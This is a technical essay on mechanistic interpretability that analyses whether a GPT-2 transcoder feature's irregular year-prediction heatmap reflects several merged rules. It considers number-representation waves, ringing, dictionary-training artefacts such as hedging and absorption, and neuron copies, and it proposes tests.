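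Repeating codes do occur. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five types of sparse autoencoder on the model Llama 3.1 8B and looked at the features most active on years. Most of the autoencoders had features for the last digit that became active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. A last-digit feature follows one simple condition, even though its active set is split into many separate pieces.

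A mixture of size and last digit can look much more irregular. Suppose that a feature's value before ReLU is

(s − 50)/10 + 2 cos(2πs/10)

The first term grows with the year, and the second peaks at every multiple of ten. The feature applies a single threshold to their sum, so it is active only for start years 39 to 41, 48 to 52, 57 to 63, and 67 on. Someone who saw only the heatmap might mistake this for three special-case detectors and a greater-than rule.

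The last row of the table matters most for judging composite features. The codes for 97 start years can easily be linearly independent in 768 dimensions. If they are, then for any set of years there is a hyperplane with exactly that set on one side, so no active set is strictly impossible on the year prompts. Some sets are still implausible because they depend on faint differences between codes, which a feature could detect only with large encoder weights.

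### Which composites remain possible

We therefore need to know something about the code before the input side rules out much, but the output side rules out a great deal whatever the code is. The table applies both limits to a single ReLU feature and its direct effects on the logits.

| Behaviour | Possible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fires for wars from the 1740s and for butter recipes, and raises 50 to 99 both times | Yes | Unrelated triggers can share one output profile |
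| Fires for one condition and raises 07, 31 and 88 | Yes | The output profile can be irregular |
| Raises 12 and 80 strongly after 11 and weakly after 75 | Yes | The activation can differ between inputs |
| Raises only 12 after 11 and only 80 after 75 | No | The table has rank two |
| Raises 12 after 11 and lowers it after 75 | No | The activation is never negative |
| Fires for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 but not for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4 | Not if the two numbers' contributions simply add up | The parallelogram constraint |

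A composite feature can have several triggers, but all of them produce the same mixture of outputs. If the correct output is 12 for one trigger and 80 for another, the feature can only raise both together, and other features have to cancel the wrong one. "Several conditional rules" accurately describes the feature only if the rules have different conditions and the same consequence.

### Possible ways around the output limit

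These limits apply to a feature's direct effect on the output, but a feature can also act through later layers. A feature at layer 9 could help activate one neuron in MLP 10 when the prompt's year is 1711 and a different one when it is 1775, and those neurons could raise the logits of different years. Such indirect effects are substantial in GPT-2. When Hanna and colleagues patched MLP 9's direct path to the output, performance fell by 28%, and when they patched its paths through later MLPs, it fell by 32%. For MLP 10, the drops were 56% and 16%.

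If feature 451291 reads at layer 9, as its number suggests, its indirect effects could matter as much as its direct ones, and its total effect could well differ in kind between start years. The conditional part of the computation would then happen in later units, which respond after some start years but not others. The heatmap wouldn't show that part, so later layers can't explain the pockets Goodfire's researchers saw in it.

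The softmax is a subtler complication, because a feature can raise a token's logit and still lower its probability. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so a token with a small boost can lose probability to one with a larger boost. Geva and colleagues' statement that a positive score increases a token's probability and a negative one decreases it therefore isn't quite right. Suppose that a feature adds 0.5 to the logit of 50 and 1.0 to the logit of 90. The probability of 50 falls if the model already strongly favours 90, but rises if nearly all the probability is on tokens that the feature doesn't affect. The same profile can therefore have opposite effects on one year's probability after different start years. The odds between 50 and 90 still always shift towards 90, and the softmax doesn't affect the heatmap's rank because the heatmap shows logits.

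Normalisation just before the unembedding allows another kind of dependence on the input. It divides the residual stream by a measure of its spread:

LayerNorm(x) = (x − mean of x) / √(variance of x + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by a fixed number only rescales a row of the heatmap. But a feature also changes the number, because what it writes adds to the stream's spread. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes a neuron that works mainly in this way. Its output weights are large but barely affect the order of the tokens. When the neuron fires, the normalisation scale goes up, all the other contributions shrink, and the model becomes less certain. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) identifies neurons of this type in GPT-2 small and shows that much of their effect passes through the normalisation.

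This effect depends on the prompt because it shrinks whatever logits are already there. It shrinks them roughly in proportion, which flattens the distribution without reordering it. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that switching off the three strongest such neurons in GPT-2 Medium changed the model's certainty but had little effect on which tokens it predicted. Normalisation could therefore weaken a preference for 12, but it is unlikely to turn it into a preference for 80.

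Negative activations are the only real exception to the table above. GPT-2's neurons use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU with a minimum of about −0.17, so they can reverse their output profile only weakly. Newer models often have gated neurons, which multiply two values computed from the input. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) explains that the activation of such a neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so the neuron can either add its output vector to the stream or subtract it.

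*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes a neuron that has two unrelated triggers with different effects, which a ReLU feature can't have. Its activation is +2.76 on code with comparison and negation operators, and −4.53 on a sentence about something that did not happen until 1817. A positive activation promotes words such as "negative" and "positive", along with dashes and closing brackets from code, and a negative activation suppresses the same tokens.

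A gated neuron's activation can be positive or negative, but the two signs must have opposite effects on the output. With an activation of +1 after 11 and −1 after 75, the neuron could raise 12 and lower 80 after 11, then do the reverse after 75. It couldn't raise only 12 after 11 and only 80 after 75. Goodfire's CLT uses ReLU, which rules out negative activations, so feature 451291 can't produce even the opposite effects.

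### Feature 451291 in these terms

The heatmap of feature 451291 has about 10,000 cells (roughly 100 rows by 100 columns), but only about 200 numbers determine them all, one activation for each start year and one profile value for each predicted year. An outer product of two uneven lists varies in both directions, yet the Goodfire team inferred "more sophisticated computational logic" partly from that variation. An isolated patch of colour appears wherever a strong row crosses a strong column, and a reader could easily mistake it for a rule that links that start year to that predicted year.

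Counting the gaps would help explain the blank rows. If the active start years form one unbroken range, or have only one gap, an arc is enough to explain them. Several gaps would suggest a richer code, perhaps one that includes the last digit. But counting gaps can't establish that the feature has several unrelated triggers, because a single cut through a suitable code can produce any of these patterns.

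Attention could also cause gaps, because the start year reaches the final position only through attention heads. Hanna and colleagues found that the strength of this attention varies unevenly across start years. If the heads pass on a weaker signal for some years, a feature close to its threshold could switch off for them, even though nothing in its encoder is specific to those years. Comparing the feature's values before ReLU with the attention weights on the start year would test this.

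The pockets, which belong to the fixed output profile, could come from several number detectors merged into one feature, but irregular profiles are common in GPT-2. Geva and colleagues asked graduate students to look for patterns among the 30 tokens that a neuron's output vector raises most, counting a pattern only if it covered at least four tokens. In a sample of 120 GPT-2 neurons, the students could assign 37% of these tokens to a pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors. Geva and colleagues think the students missed some patterns, and CLT features may have more regular profiles than neurons. Still, if most of the tokens that a typical neuron raises most have no recognisable theme, the four pockets are weak evidence that feature 451291 merges separate detectors.

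## Uneven output patterns that come from how models represent numbers

A feature's output profile, D · u_t, depends on both D, the vector the feature writes, and the year vectors u_t. The composite reading attributes the unevenness of feature 451291 to D, which would contain several number detectors merged into one. But the unevenness could also come from the year vectors. If GPT-2 arranges them in a pattern that repeats or ripples, a feature with one simple purpose can still raise some scattered years and lower others.

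Suppose that each year vector is a fixed matrix C times a short list B(t) of functions of the year. Then

D · u_t = D · C B(t) = w · B(t), with w = CᵀD

so every feature's profile is a weighted sum of the same few functions. If some of those functions are waves, most profiles will contain waves. There is good evidence that language models represent numbers in this way, although most of it comes from models much larger than GPT-2 small.

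### Numbers on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran GPT-J on every integer from 0 to 360 and applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence into waves, to the residual stream after the first layer. Waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out. For numbers up to 99, the stream also varied along a roughly straight line. They therefore modelled each number a with nine functions:

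a, together with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each cosine and sine pair places numbers on a circle, with one full turn every T numbers. The linear term stretches the circles into a helix. The period of 100 is partly an assumption, based on the fact that people write numbers in base 10.

To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers gave GPT-J an addition problem with the wrong first number, then replaced the model's internal state at that number with the helix fitted to the right one. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the real state and 3.09 with a polynomial fit. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. On three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than an equally large set of principal components, so it misses some of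 the structure the model uses. None of the tasks involved comparing two numbers.

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2025) describe the representation of numbers digit by digit. They trained probes on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to place each digit of a number on its own circle. On numbers not used in training, the base-10 probes got every digit right 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral. Base-5 probes scored 67% and 72%, and no other base scored above 16%. For years from 00 to 99, this description is close to the helix, because the tens digit completes its circle once every hundred years, in ten steps.

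They also tested comparisons, which are closer to the year task. When two numbers differed in a single digit, Llama picked the larger one 94% of the time for the units digit, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds. A model that compared positions on a line should make far more mistakes on 121 and 122 than on 121 and 171. But the circles may be only part of how Llama represents numbers. Moving a digit half a turn round its circle, which should change it by 5, produced exactly the intended number only 10% to 15% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random replacements.

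In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced such a code to individual neurons. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month comes six months after August, and found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and only later converts 14 to February. Much of the addition happens in 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the neurons in one layer. Setting those 28 to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. The neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with its own period.

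Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account from May 2026, gives the example of 17, which sits at 1 on the period-2 circle, 2 on the period-5 circle, 7 on the period-10 circle and 17 on the period-100 circle. One neuron in the period-10 group fires for both 06:00 and 16:00. Someone who didn't know about the circles might take it for two unrelated detectors. However, the researchers could steer the model's answers only after enlarging the circles to many times their natural size.

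The code seems to be common. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that wave-based probes worked well across the layers of six language models. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in GPT-2's number embeddings. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them, so these embeddings are also the vectors u_t, and any waves in them can pass directly into output profiles.

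Such peaks don't prove that a model can use the last digit. Fu and colleagues found the same peaks in how often each number occurs in web text. They also trained an LSTM, an older type of network, whose embeddings had a larger peak at period 10 than their transformer's, yet a linear probe recovered last digits from them no better than chance. The peaks are still relevant to the pockets, because a profile picks up variation in the year vectors whether or not the model can use it.

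### One rule, many bands

A circle can turn a single rule into a scattered pattern on either axis of a year heatmap. On the input axis, consider a feature that is active whenever

cos(2π(n − 2)/10) > 0.5

The cosine is 1 for years ending in 2, 0.81 for years ending in 1 or 3, and at most 0.31 for the rest. The feature is therefore active in ten separate bands, from 01–03 to 91–93, although it applies one threshold to one circle. If the peak moves to years ending in 1 and the threshold rises to 0.9, the feature is active only for years ending in 1. This is close to the pattern Goodfire reported for feature 475549.

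Output profiles have no threshold, so on that axis a wave simply adds to the feature's general trend. Take the profile

p(n) = 0.01(n − 40) + 0.3 cos(2πn/10)

The first term favours years above 40, and the second favours multiples of ten.

| Predicted year | Trend | Wave | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.20 | +0.30 | +0.10 |
| 25 | −0.15 | −0.30 | −0.45 |
| 30 | −0.10 | +0.30 | +0.20 |
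| 50 | +0.10 | +0.30 | +0.40 |
| 55 | +0.15 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| 75 | +0.35 | −0.30 | +0.05 |

This profile raises 20 and 30 and lowers 45 and 55, all against the trend, without any special rule for those years. The wave may be only a side effect. If the direction that separates early years from late ones is not quite at right angles to the circle, a feature whose only role is to raise late years will also pick up some of the wave.

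Two other features in Goodfire's year study look like nearly pure waves. Feature 399423 raises even years and lowers odd ones, which is exactly a wave with period 2. Feature 456115 raises multiples of five and lowers the years on either side of them. This fits a wave with period 2.5, which is 1 at every multiple of five and −0.81 one year to either side, whereas a wave with period 5 is still positive (0.31) one year from its peak. Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula has no wave with period 2.5, so a fit to year profiles should allow a separate value for each last digit, which covers every pattern that repeats every ten years.

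### Ringing

Pockets can also arise without any decimal pattern. In the curve of character counts from Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues found that nearby counts have similar vectors. As the distance between counts grows, their vectors point in partly opposite directions, then become similar again. The researchers call this "ringing", a term from signal processing for the ripples around a sharp peak.

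Ringing appears when a model packs many values into few dimensions. In a toy example, points lie on a circle, each similar to its neighbours and at right angles to the points further away. This arrangement needs many dimensions. If only the five most important are kept, neighbours remain similar, but the distant points can't all stay at right angles, and their similarity to each other forms ripples. Ripples also appeared in a simulation in which 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere attracted their near neighbours and repelled all the others.

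To see what ringing could do to a profile, place 100 years on a circle and keep five dimensions with equal weight. The similarity between two years that are d apart is then

[1 + 2 cos(2πd/100) + 2 cos(4πd/100)] / 5

This is 1 at a distance of 0, about −0.25 at a distance of 30 and 0.2 at a distance of 50. A feature whose D pointed at the year 60 would therefore lower years near 30 and 90 and raise years near 10. The increase near 10 would look like the output of a second detector, although the feature has only one target.

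Gurnee and colleagues note that other researchers have seen similar ringing in representations of twentieth-century years and in GPT-2's token position vectors. These findings make ringing plausible in GPT-2's representations of two-digit year tokens, but it remains untested there.

### Why the number code may not explain feature 451291

Feature 451291 has raised pockets around 4 and 12 and lowered pockets around 72 and 80, which fit these patterns poorly. A code that repeats every ten years would put matching pockets ten years apart, but these are eight years apart.

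The years 12 and 72 are a bigger problem, because the feature raises 12 and lowers 72. Both end in 2, so any last-digit code adds the same amount to each, while a steady trend towards later years adds more to 72. Together, they would put 72 above 12. A wave with period 20 also adds the same amount to both, because the years are exactly three periods apart. Slower waves, with periods such as 50 or 100, could reverse the order, but they would have to do so without cancelling the feature's general preference for years above 39.

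The absence of other pockets is also evidence against a ten-year wave. In the worked example, the pockets lie fairly close to 40, where the trend is weak enough for the wave to outweigh it. A ten-year wave strong enough to raise 4 against a steady trend would also raise 14, 24 and 34, but the Goodfire team mention no pockets there.

A wave with period 8 that peaks at 4 and 12 would match all four pockets, because its low points include 72 and 80. But it would also peak at 20, 28 and 36, and researchers don't usually find period 8. Feucht and colleagues tried every period up to 150 on addition problems in Llama 3.1 8B and could reliably recover only 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Fu and colleagues found some trace of period 4 in a transformer they trained, where a probe for the remainder after division by 4 scored 34.9 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). A wave with period 4 can't explain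 the pockets either, because it has the same value at 4, 12, 72 and 80, which are all multiples of four.

Ringing can produce more closely spaced ripples, but only with more dimensions. In the construction above, ripples eight years apart need about 25 dimensions instead of five, and they would also appear along the whole profile.

These arguments depend on the exact positions of the pockets, which the Goodfire team give only as "around" those years. If the feature raised 11 and lowered 73, the argument from last digits would fail. The pocket around 4 may also be a special case, because the model has to write that year as "04". Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100, where numbers gain a third digit. GPT-2 might likewise represent numbers with a leading zero differently.

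Waves also can't describe every number feature. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found features for numbers that begin with 9 or 95, which they say Fourier terms can't describe. Another feature promotes "simple numbers", meaning small numbers, multiples of 100 and a few others such as 360. Its outputs are scattered but plausibly share one theme, so 451291 might not be a composite even if the number code doesn't explain its pockets. Ameisen and colleagues also suspect that some of their less important, roughly periodic features are artefacts of the number code.

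### Fitting the profile and comparing it with random directions

The Goodfire team suggested comparing CLT features with Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix but didn't do so. The two tests below are therefore proposals, and nobody seems to have run either on feature 451291.

One test is to fit the feature's profile with a straight line, a free value for each last digit, and waves with periods of 50 and 100. This fit has 14 adjustable terms besides a constant, so it would explain about 14% of the variation in 100 random numbers by chance. A researcher should therefore leave out some years, including those in the pockets, and check whether a fit to the rest predicts them. Kantamneni and Tegmark's shuffled-order control would also work.

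If the fit predicted the pockets, they would no longer be evidence for several rules. That still wouldn't prove the feature is clean, because the sum of two merged detectors that both use the number code would also be a line plus some waves. If the fit failed, GPT-2's year vectors might contain a wave that the fit left out. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) scored every period from 2 to 100 at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. A similar scan of GPT-2's year vectors would reveal any eight-year component.

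The other test compares the feature with random directions. A researcher would replace D with many random vectors, compute a profile for each and count how many have pockets as strong as those of 451291. The outcome is partly predictable because the average product of a random profile's values at years s and t is proportional to u_s · u_t. Any ripple in the similarities between year vectors will therefore also appear in the profiles of meaningless directions.

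Fu and colleagues computed a spectrum that adds up the strength of each wave over all the embedding dimensions, so it is proportional to the average spectrum of a random direction's profile. If their result for GPT-2 holds for the two-digit year tokens, random directions should already show ripples at periods 2, 5 and 10.

Random directions would be a weak control, however, since most of them have no strong preference for later years. A fairer version would add the feature's own trend to each random profile and scale the random part to match the rest of the feature's variation. Profiles of other features from the same layer would be a useful second control. Feucht and colleagues used a similar baseline when they compared their 28 neurons with the average over all neurons in the layer. If pockets like those of 451291 were common in either control, they would be weak evidence about the feature.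 If they were rare, the explanation would have to be specific to D, and merged detectors would be one candidate.

Neither test requires Goodfire's CLT weights. A researcher could estimate the profile, up to its scale, from the colours in the heatmap's row for 1711, which must be active. They could take the year vectors from GPT-2's public weights. Reading values from colours would be imprecise, but it should show whether the pockets are at 12 and 72.

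## How dictionary training produces mixtures and gaps

If GPT-2's year vectors don't explain the pockets of feature 451291, the cause must lie in the vectors the feature writes, which come from training a CLT. The training loss rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features. A feature that mixes two concepts, or has holes in an otherwise simple condition, can help with both goals. The oddities of 451291 could therefore be by-products of training, or the CLT could have copied them from GPT-2's neurons.

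### When a mixed feature is the best one

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, studied SAEs on data whose true concepts they had chosen themselves. Each concept has its own direction v, at right angles to all the others, and an input is the sum of the directions of the concepts present:

x = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₙvₙ

where each c is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. The rate of an SAE is its average number of active features, and its distortion is its average squared error. Its polysemanticity comes from comparing each feature with every true direction:

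P = average over features of (1 − largest squared cosine)

A feature that points along one concept contributes 0 to this average, and a feature halfway between two concepts contributes 0.5.

The paper's most general theorem is that a tighter limit on P can never reduce the rate or distortion that an SAE needs. This is true almost by definition, because the best SAE in a restricted set can't be better than the best one in the full set. The theorem doesn't show whether clean features require any more rate or distortion.

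The cost becomes clearer in a simplified SAE whose features write whole concepts or nothing. If each feature stands for one concept, then

rate + distortion = average number of concepts per input

Each concept present either needs an active feature or adds one unit of error. A feature that writes two concepts together can do better, because a single activation removes two units of error.

Suppose there are three concepts, A, B and C, and room for only two features. A and B occur together on 10% of inputs, A occurs alone on 2%, B alone on 4% and C alone on 20%. The other inputs contain none of the three.

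| What the two features represent | Average number active | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| B; C | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| A and B together; C | 0.30 | 0.06 |

The mixed dictionary is better in both columns. A third feature would allow a separate one for each concept and remove the error, but the average number active would rise to 0.46, so a strong enough sparsity penalty would still favour the mixture. With two features and both allowed to be active, merging A with B beats representing B and C separately exactly when

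P(A and B) > P(B without A)

or, in words, when A accompanies more than half of B's occurrences.

Mencattini and colleagues stress that this condition concerns how often concepts occur together, not how strongly they correlate, and give an example of merging with zero correlation. The distinction matters less for rare concepts. If A is present on 1% of inputs, it can accompany most occurrences of B only if the two are strongly correlated. The exact inequalities assume all-or-nothing features and right angles, which real models don't have.

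The theory concerns SAEs, but a transcoder's loss has the same two parts, so the same incentive should apply to whatever an MLP writes. The theory explains mixed outputs better than mixed triggers. The merged feature in the example fires when A and B are both present and then writes both. This gives no reason for a detector for wars starting in the 1720s to merge with one for wars starting in the 1760s, because a sentence about one war contains only one start year. The theory fits the pockets of 451291 better, provided that GPT-2 often raises years around 4 and 12 in the same contexts as years above 39.

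Mixing can also explain lowered years. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single feature on data with two concepts. When the concepts were independent, the feature represented the first cleanly. When the second concept occurred only with the first, the feature took on some of the second, with about a quarter of the cosine similarity it had to the first. When the concepts tended to exclude each other, the feature took on a negative amount of the second. This is probably because the SAE's bias adds a little of the second concept to every output, and the feature subtracts some of it where that concept is less likely. The lowered pockets around 72 and 80 could have a similar cause, although nobody has checked.

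They call this mixing hedging, and it is worst in narrow dictionaries. To measure it, they added 64 features to real, trained SAEs, continued training, and recorded how far the old decoder vectors moved along the new ones. They tested SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with 128 to 65,536 features. Hedging was much stronger in those with 4,096 features or fewer, but all of them showed some. Goodfire's CLT has far more than 4,096 features and imitates a smaller model, so its hedging is probably mild.

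### What one feature can separate

A dictionary also mixes concepts if no single feature could separate them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, define a concept as the set of inputs to which it applies and use convex hulls to work out which concepts a ReLU feature can pick out. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains the points and every straight line between them. One feature can pick out exactly the inputs in a concept if and only if their hull neither overlaps nor touches the hull of all other inputs.

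If the start years lie on a straight line, no single feature can pick out the 1740s. A researcher can still isolate them with two features, one active above 39 and the other active below 50, by counting only the years on which both fire. This method has a weaker requirement, which is only that the concept's hull contain no other inputs. A concept covering the 1720s and the 1760s doesn't meet it, because its hull contains the decades in between.

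Adding features to a dictionary therefore can't always separate concepts, and Zhang and colleagues note that this is a particular problem for nested concepts. To separate "later years" from "later years except after 1756", the model needs a signal specific to 1756 that moves that year off the line. Their theorems cover which features could exist, but not which ones training finds.

### Splitting and absorption

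Gaps often appear where a general concept and a narrower one overlap. The simplest case is feature splitting, in which a wider dictionary replaces one general feature with several specific ones. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with one feature for tokens starting with a capital L and another for tokens starting with a lowercase l. Each feature is inactive where the other is active, but both are easy to describe.

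Feature absorption produces stranger gaps. Let f₀ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₁ the direction for the word "short". Since "short" always starts with S, its input is f₀ + f₁, while the input for other S words is f₀. A clean dictionary needs two active features for "short", each with activation 1.

Training can remove one of the two activations for "short". If the "short" feature's decoder becomes f₀ + f₁, that feature reconstructs the whole input alone. The general feature must then stay off, or the output would contain f₀ twice. An encoder of f₀ − f₁ gives the general feature a value of 0 for "short" and 1 for other S words. The reconstruction is still perfect, and if all decoder vectors have length 1, the activations for "short" add up to √2 (about 1.41) instead of 2.

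Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on a toy dataset with this structure. The SAE learned exactly this solution, and they proved that it lowers the training loss. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them cleanly.

The same pattern appears in Gemma 2 2B. Feature 6510 of one SAE is active on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short", where feature 1085 is active instead. Feature 1085's decoder is only about a fifth as well aligned with the "starts with S" direction, but the feature fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Switching it off had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After the "starts with S" direction was removed from its decoder, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. This is strong evidence that 1085 represents the first letter of "short" in place of 6510.

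Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. *Tree SAE* (2026) still uses their first-letter test. Hedging decreases with width, so absorption is the more likely problem in a CLT as wide as Goodfire's. Hedging puts some of the second concept into both the encoder and the decoder, whereas absorption puts a negative amount of it into the general feature's encoder and leaves the decoder clean. This comparison is harder for a transcoder, because its encoder reads one kind of vector and its decoder writes another.

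### Absorption as a cause of blank rows

Absorption could explain the blank rows of 451291 even if the feature follows only one rule. Suppose 451291 only promotes later years in general, and the CLT also has a narrow feature for the start year 56, much as 349410 is active only for 11. If the narrow feature's decoder also promotes later years in general, 451291 can stay off after 1756. The row for 56 would then be blank, even though GPT-2 treats 1756 like any other year. Feature 349410 itself can't explain any of the gaps, because 451291 is also active after 1711.

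There is also some evidence against absorption in transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that neither splitting nor absorption appears in their transcoders by default. But they mainly studied single-layer transcoders that use JumpReLU or keep only the strongest activations, while Goodfire's CLT uses plain ReLU and spans all layers.

Absorption and a merger of unrelated detectors predict different things:

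| What to measure | Absorption | Merger |
|---|---|---|
| Other features in the blank rows | A specialised feature is active exactly there | No particular feature takes over |
| Output of the specialised feature | Includes the push towards later years that 451291 normally adds | No prediction |
| Total effect of all features | Continues across the gap | May change at the gap |
| Active rows on either side of the gap | Share one condition | Have unrelated triggers |
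| Encoder of 451291 | Contains a negative amount of the narrow condition | Responds to several unrelated conditions |

The first row of the table isn't enough to show absorption, because many of the CLT's features are active on any given token, and some may be specific to the start year whether or not absorption has occurred. The specialised feature must also write the missing output. Both explanations can be true, since a merged feature can have holes. A graph for one of the blank start years would be a good first step, because it would list the features that are active when 451291 is not.

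### Features for single examples

Repeated text can also create gaps, even if the model itself treats that text like any other. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders to imitate a network that takes the absolute value of every input coordinate:

|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

On random data, a transcoder learned almost exactly these ReLU units. Olah then replaced 5% of the data with one repeated point p, which has 1 in its first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned a new feature of the form

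p · ReLU(λ p · x − b)

which fires on p and writes p. The original network has no special rule for this point, but one active feature can now do the work of three. The ordinary features for those three coordinates also rotated so that they no longer fired on p, leaving a gap in each of them. Such features formed only with both repetition and a sparsity penalty.

This is close to absorption, except that the narrow condition is a single example rather than a concept. Web text presumably repeats some pairs of years, such as 1756 and 1763 for the Seven Years' War. A CLT could learn a feature for that pair and switch off more general features after 1756. However, GPT-2 may have memorised the pair too, in which case the feature would be faithful. Olah calls the note preliminary, and its toy network is far simpler than GPT-2.

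A possible remedy is to make the transcoder match the network's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how each output responds to a small change in each input. When Olah added a term for this to the loss, the feature for p disappeared, but the ordinary features stayed slightly rotated.

CLTs can go further and replace a computation with a lookup table. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a CLT trained on a toy network that tests whether two XOR conditions both hold. Four of the CLT's eight live features each matched one combination of inputs for which the answer is "true", and wrote the intermediate results and the final answer together. In the post's experiment on GPT-2 small, a CLT had over three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while single-layer transcoders trained in a similar way showed no such imbalance.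 This suggests that CLT features in GPT-2 may also skip steps. If so, the output profile of 451291 could combine the results of several steps that GPT-2 performs separately.

### Mixtures inherited from neurons

In all these explanations, dictionary training creates the mixture or gap, but GPT-2 may have contained it already. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoder features with the neurons of the MLPs that the transcoders imitate. They call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above about 0.7 with the corresponding weights of a single neuron.

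Across 13 open-source transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, these copies were usually a small share of the dictionary's features but a large share of its activations. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, they made up 5.9% of features but 57.9% of all feature activations in the 1B model, and 37.1% of features but 82.8% of activations in the 27B model. They also made up at least 40% of the nodes in late layers of attribution graphs for every transcoder but one.

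The other features seem less tied to the original model. The transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to the MLP's. The neuron features alone had the same score, while the remaining features scored only 0.05. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders with 256,000 features from different random starting points, about 20,400 features appeared in both, and 12,600 of these were neuron features. If Goodfire's CLT were retrained several times and a feature like 451291 reappeared, it would therefore probably reflect something in GPT-2. Its absence would be weak evidence against this, since most features in the transcoder experiment did not reappear.

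One dictionary can have a feature that copies a neuron's mixture of meanings, while another dictionary separates them. In Gemma 3 4B, one neuron is active on both "red" and "transparent", and a feature in one transcoder copies both meanings. Another transcoder for the same model has features that fire only on "red", and their decoders are roughly weighted sums of a few neurons, including this one. This example comes from a single prompt.

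Their arithmetic example shows that features that don't match a neuron can be hard to dismiss. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found 87 features that write to the same subspace as the 28 addition neurons of Feucht and colleagues. Removing the 63 features that most closely copy those neurons cut the model's accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 75.2%. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, and the researchers consider them artefacts of training. But removing all 87 cut accuracy to 30.6%, so the 24 seem to matter once the others are gone.

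Neurons can also form small circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tested Llama 3.1 8B on sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject, such as "The secretaries near the cars have". The researchers ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice between singular and plural, kept the most important ones, and set the rest to their average activations. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and setting only those neurons to their averages removed nearly all of it. Circuits made of SAE features were no smaller. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because the coordinates of the MLP's output were treated as neurons, and circuits made of those coordinates had to be about 100 times larger.

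This result weakens the assumption that an irregular neuron must be an unhelpful unit that a dictionary ought to break up. It doesn't show that neurons are clean, though. The test measures how few units are enough for a task, not how many meanings each unit has, so a neuron with two unrelated triggers could easily be among the 200.

We don't know whether 451291 is a neuron feature. None of the 13 transcoders Shabalin and Piotrowski studied was for GPT-2, and in the Gemma 3 family neuron features were rarest in the smallest model. Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked briefly at two CLTs, where features that matched neurons less well wrote more of their output to later layers. So 451291 is more likely to be a neuron feature if it writes mostly to its own layer.

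A researcher could look for the original neuron without Goodfire's weights. If 451291 reads at layer 9, the candidates are the neurons of GPT-2's MLP 9, whose weights are public. A matching neuron would favour later years and have the same four pockets. The match might be imperfect, because the CLT feature also writes to layers 10 and 11. The neuron's heatmap might also have fewer blank rows, because GELU seldom gives an exact zero and, in Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature fired only about a third as often as its neuron. A match would mean that the pockets come from GPT-2 itself, even if CLT training had added some of the gaps.

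## Testing a feature on every input of a task and on ordinary text

If feature 451291 turned out to be a copy of a GPT-2 neuron, we would know where its pockets come from, but not whether one rule or several produce them. To find out, a researcher has to compare the feature's behaviour with candidate rules on many inputs. Arithmetic is convenient because it has few enough inputs to run them all.

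Suppose a neuron fires for 12 + 40 and for 62 + 15. It might respond to first numbers that end in 2, to second numbers divisible by 5, or to sums between 50 and 80. Plotting its response to every pair of numbers on a grid helps distinguish these possibilities. A rule about one number produces stripes, a rule about the sum produces diagonal bands, and a rule about both last digits produces a lattice of isolated points. A neuron that follows two unrelated rules should show two of these patterns on the same grid.

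### The "bag of heuristics"

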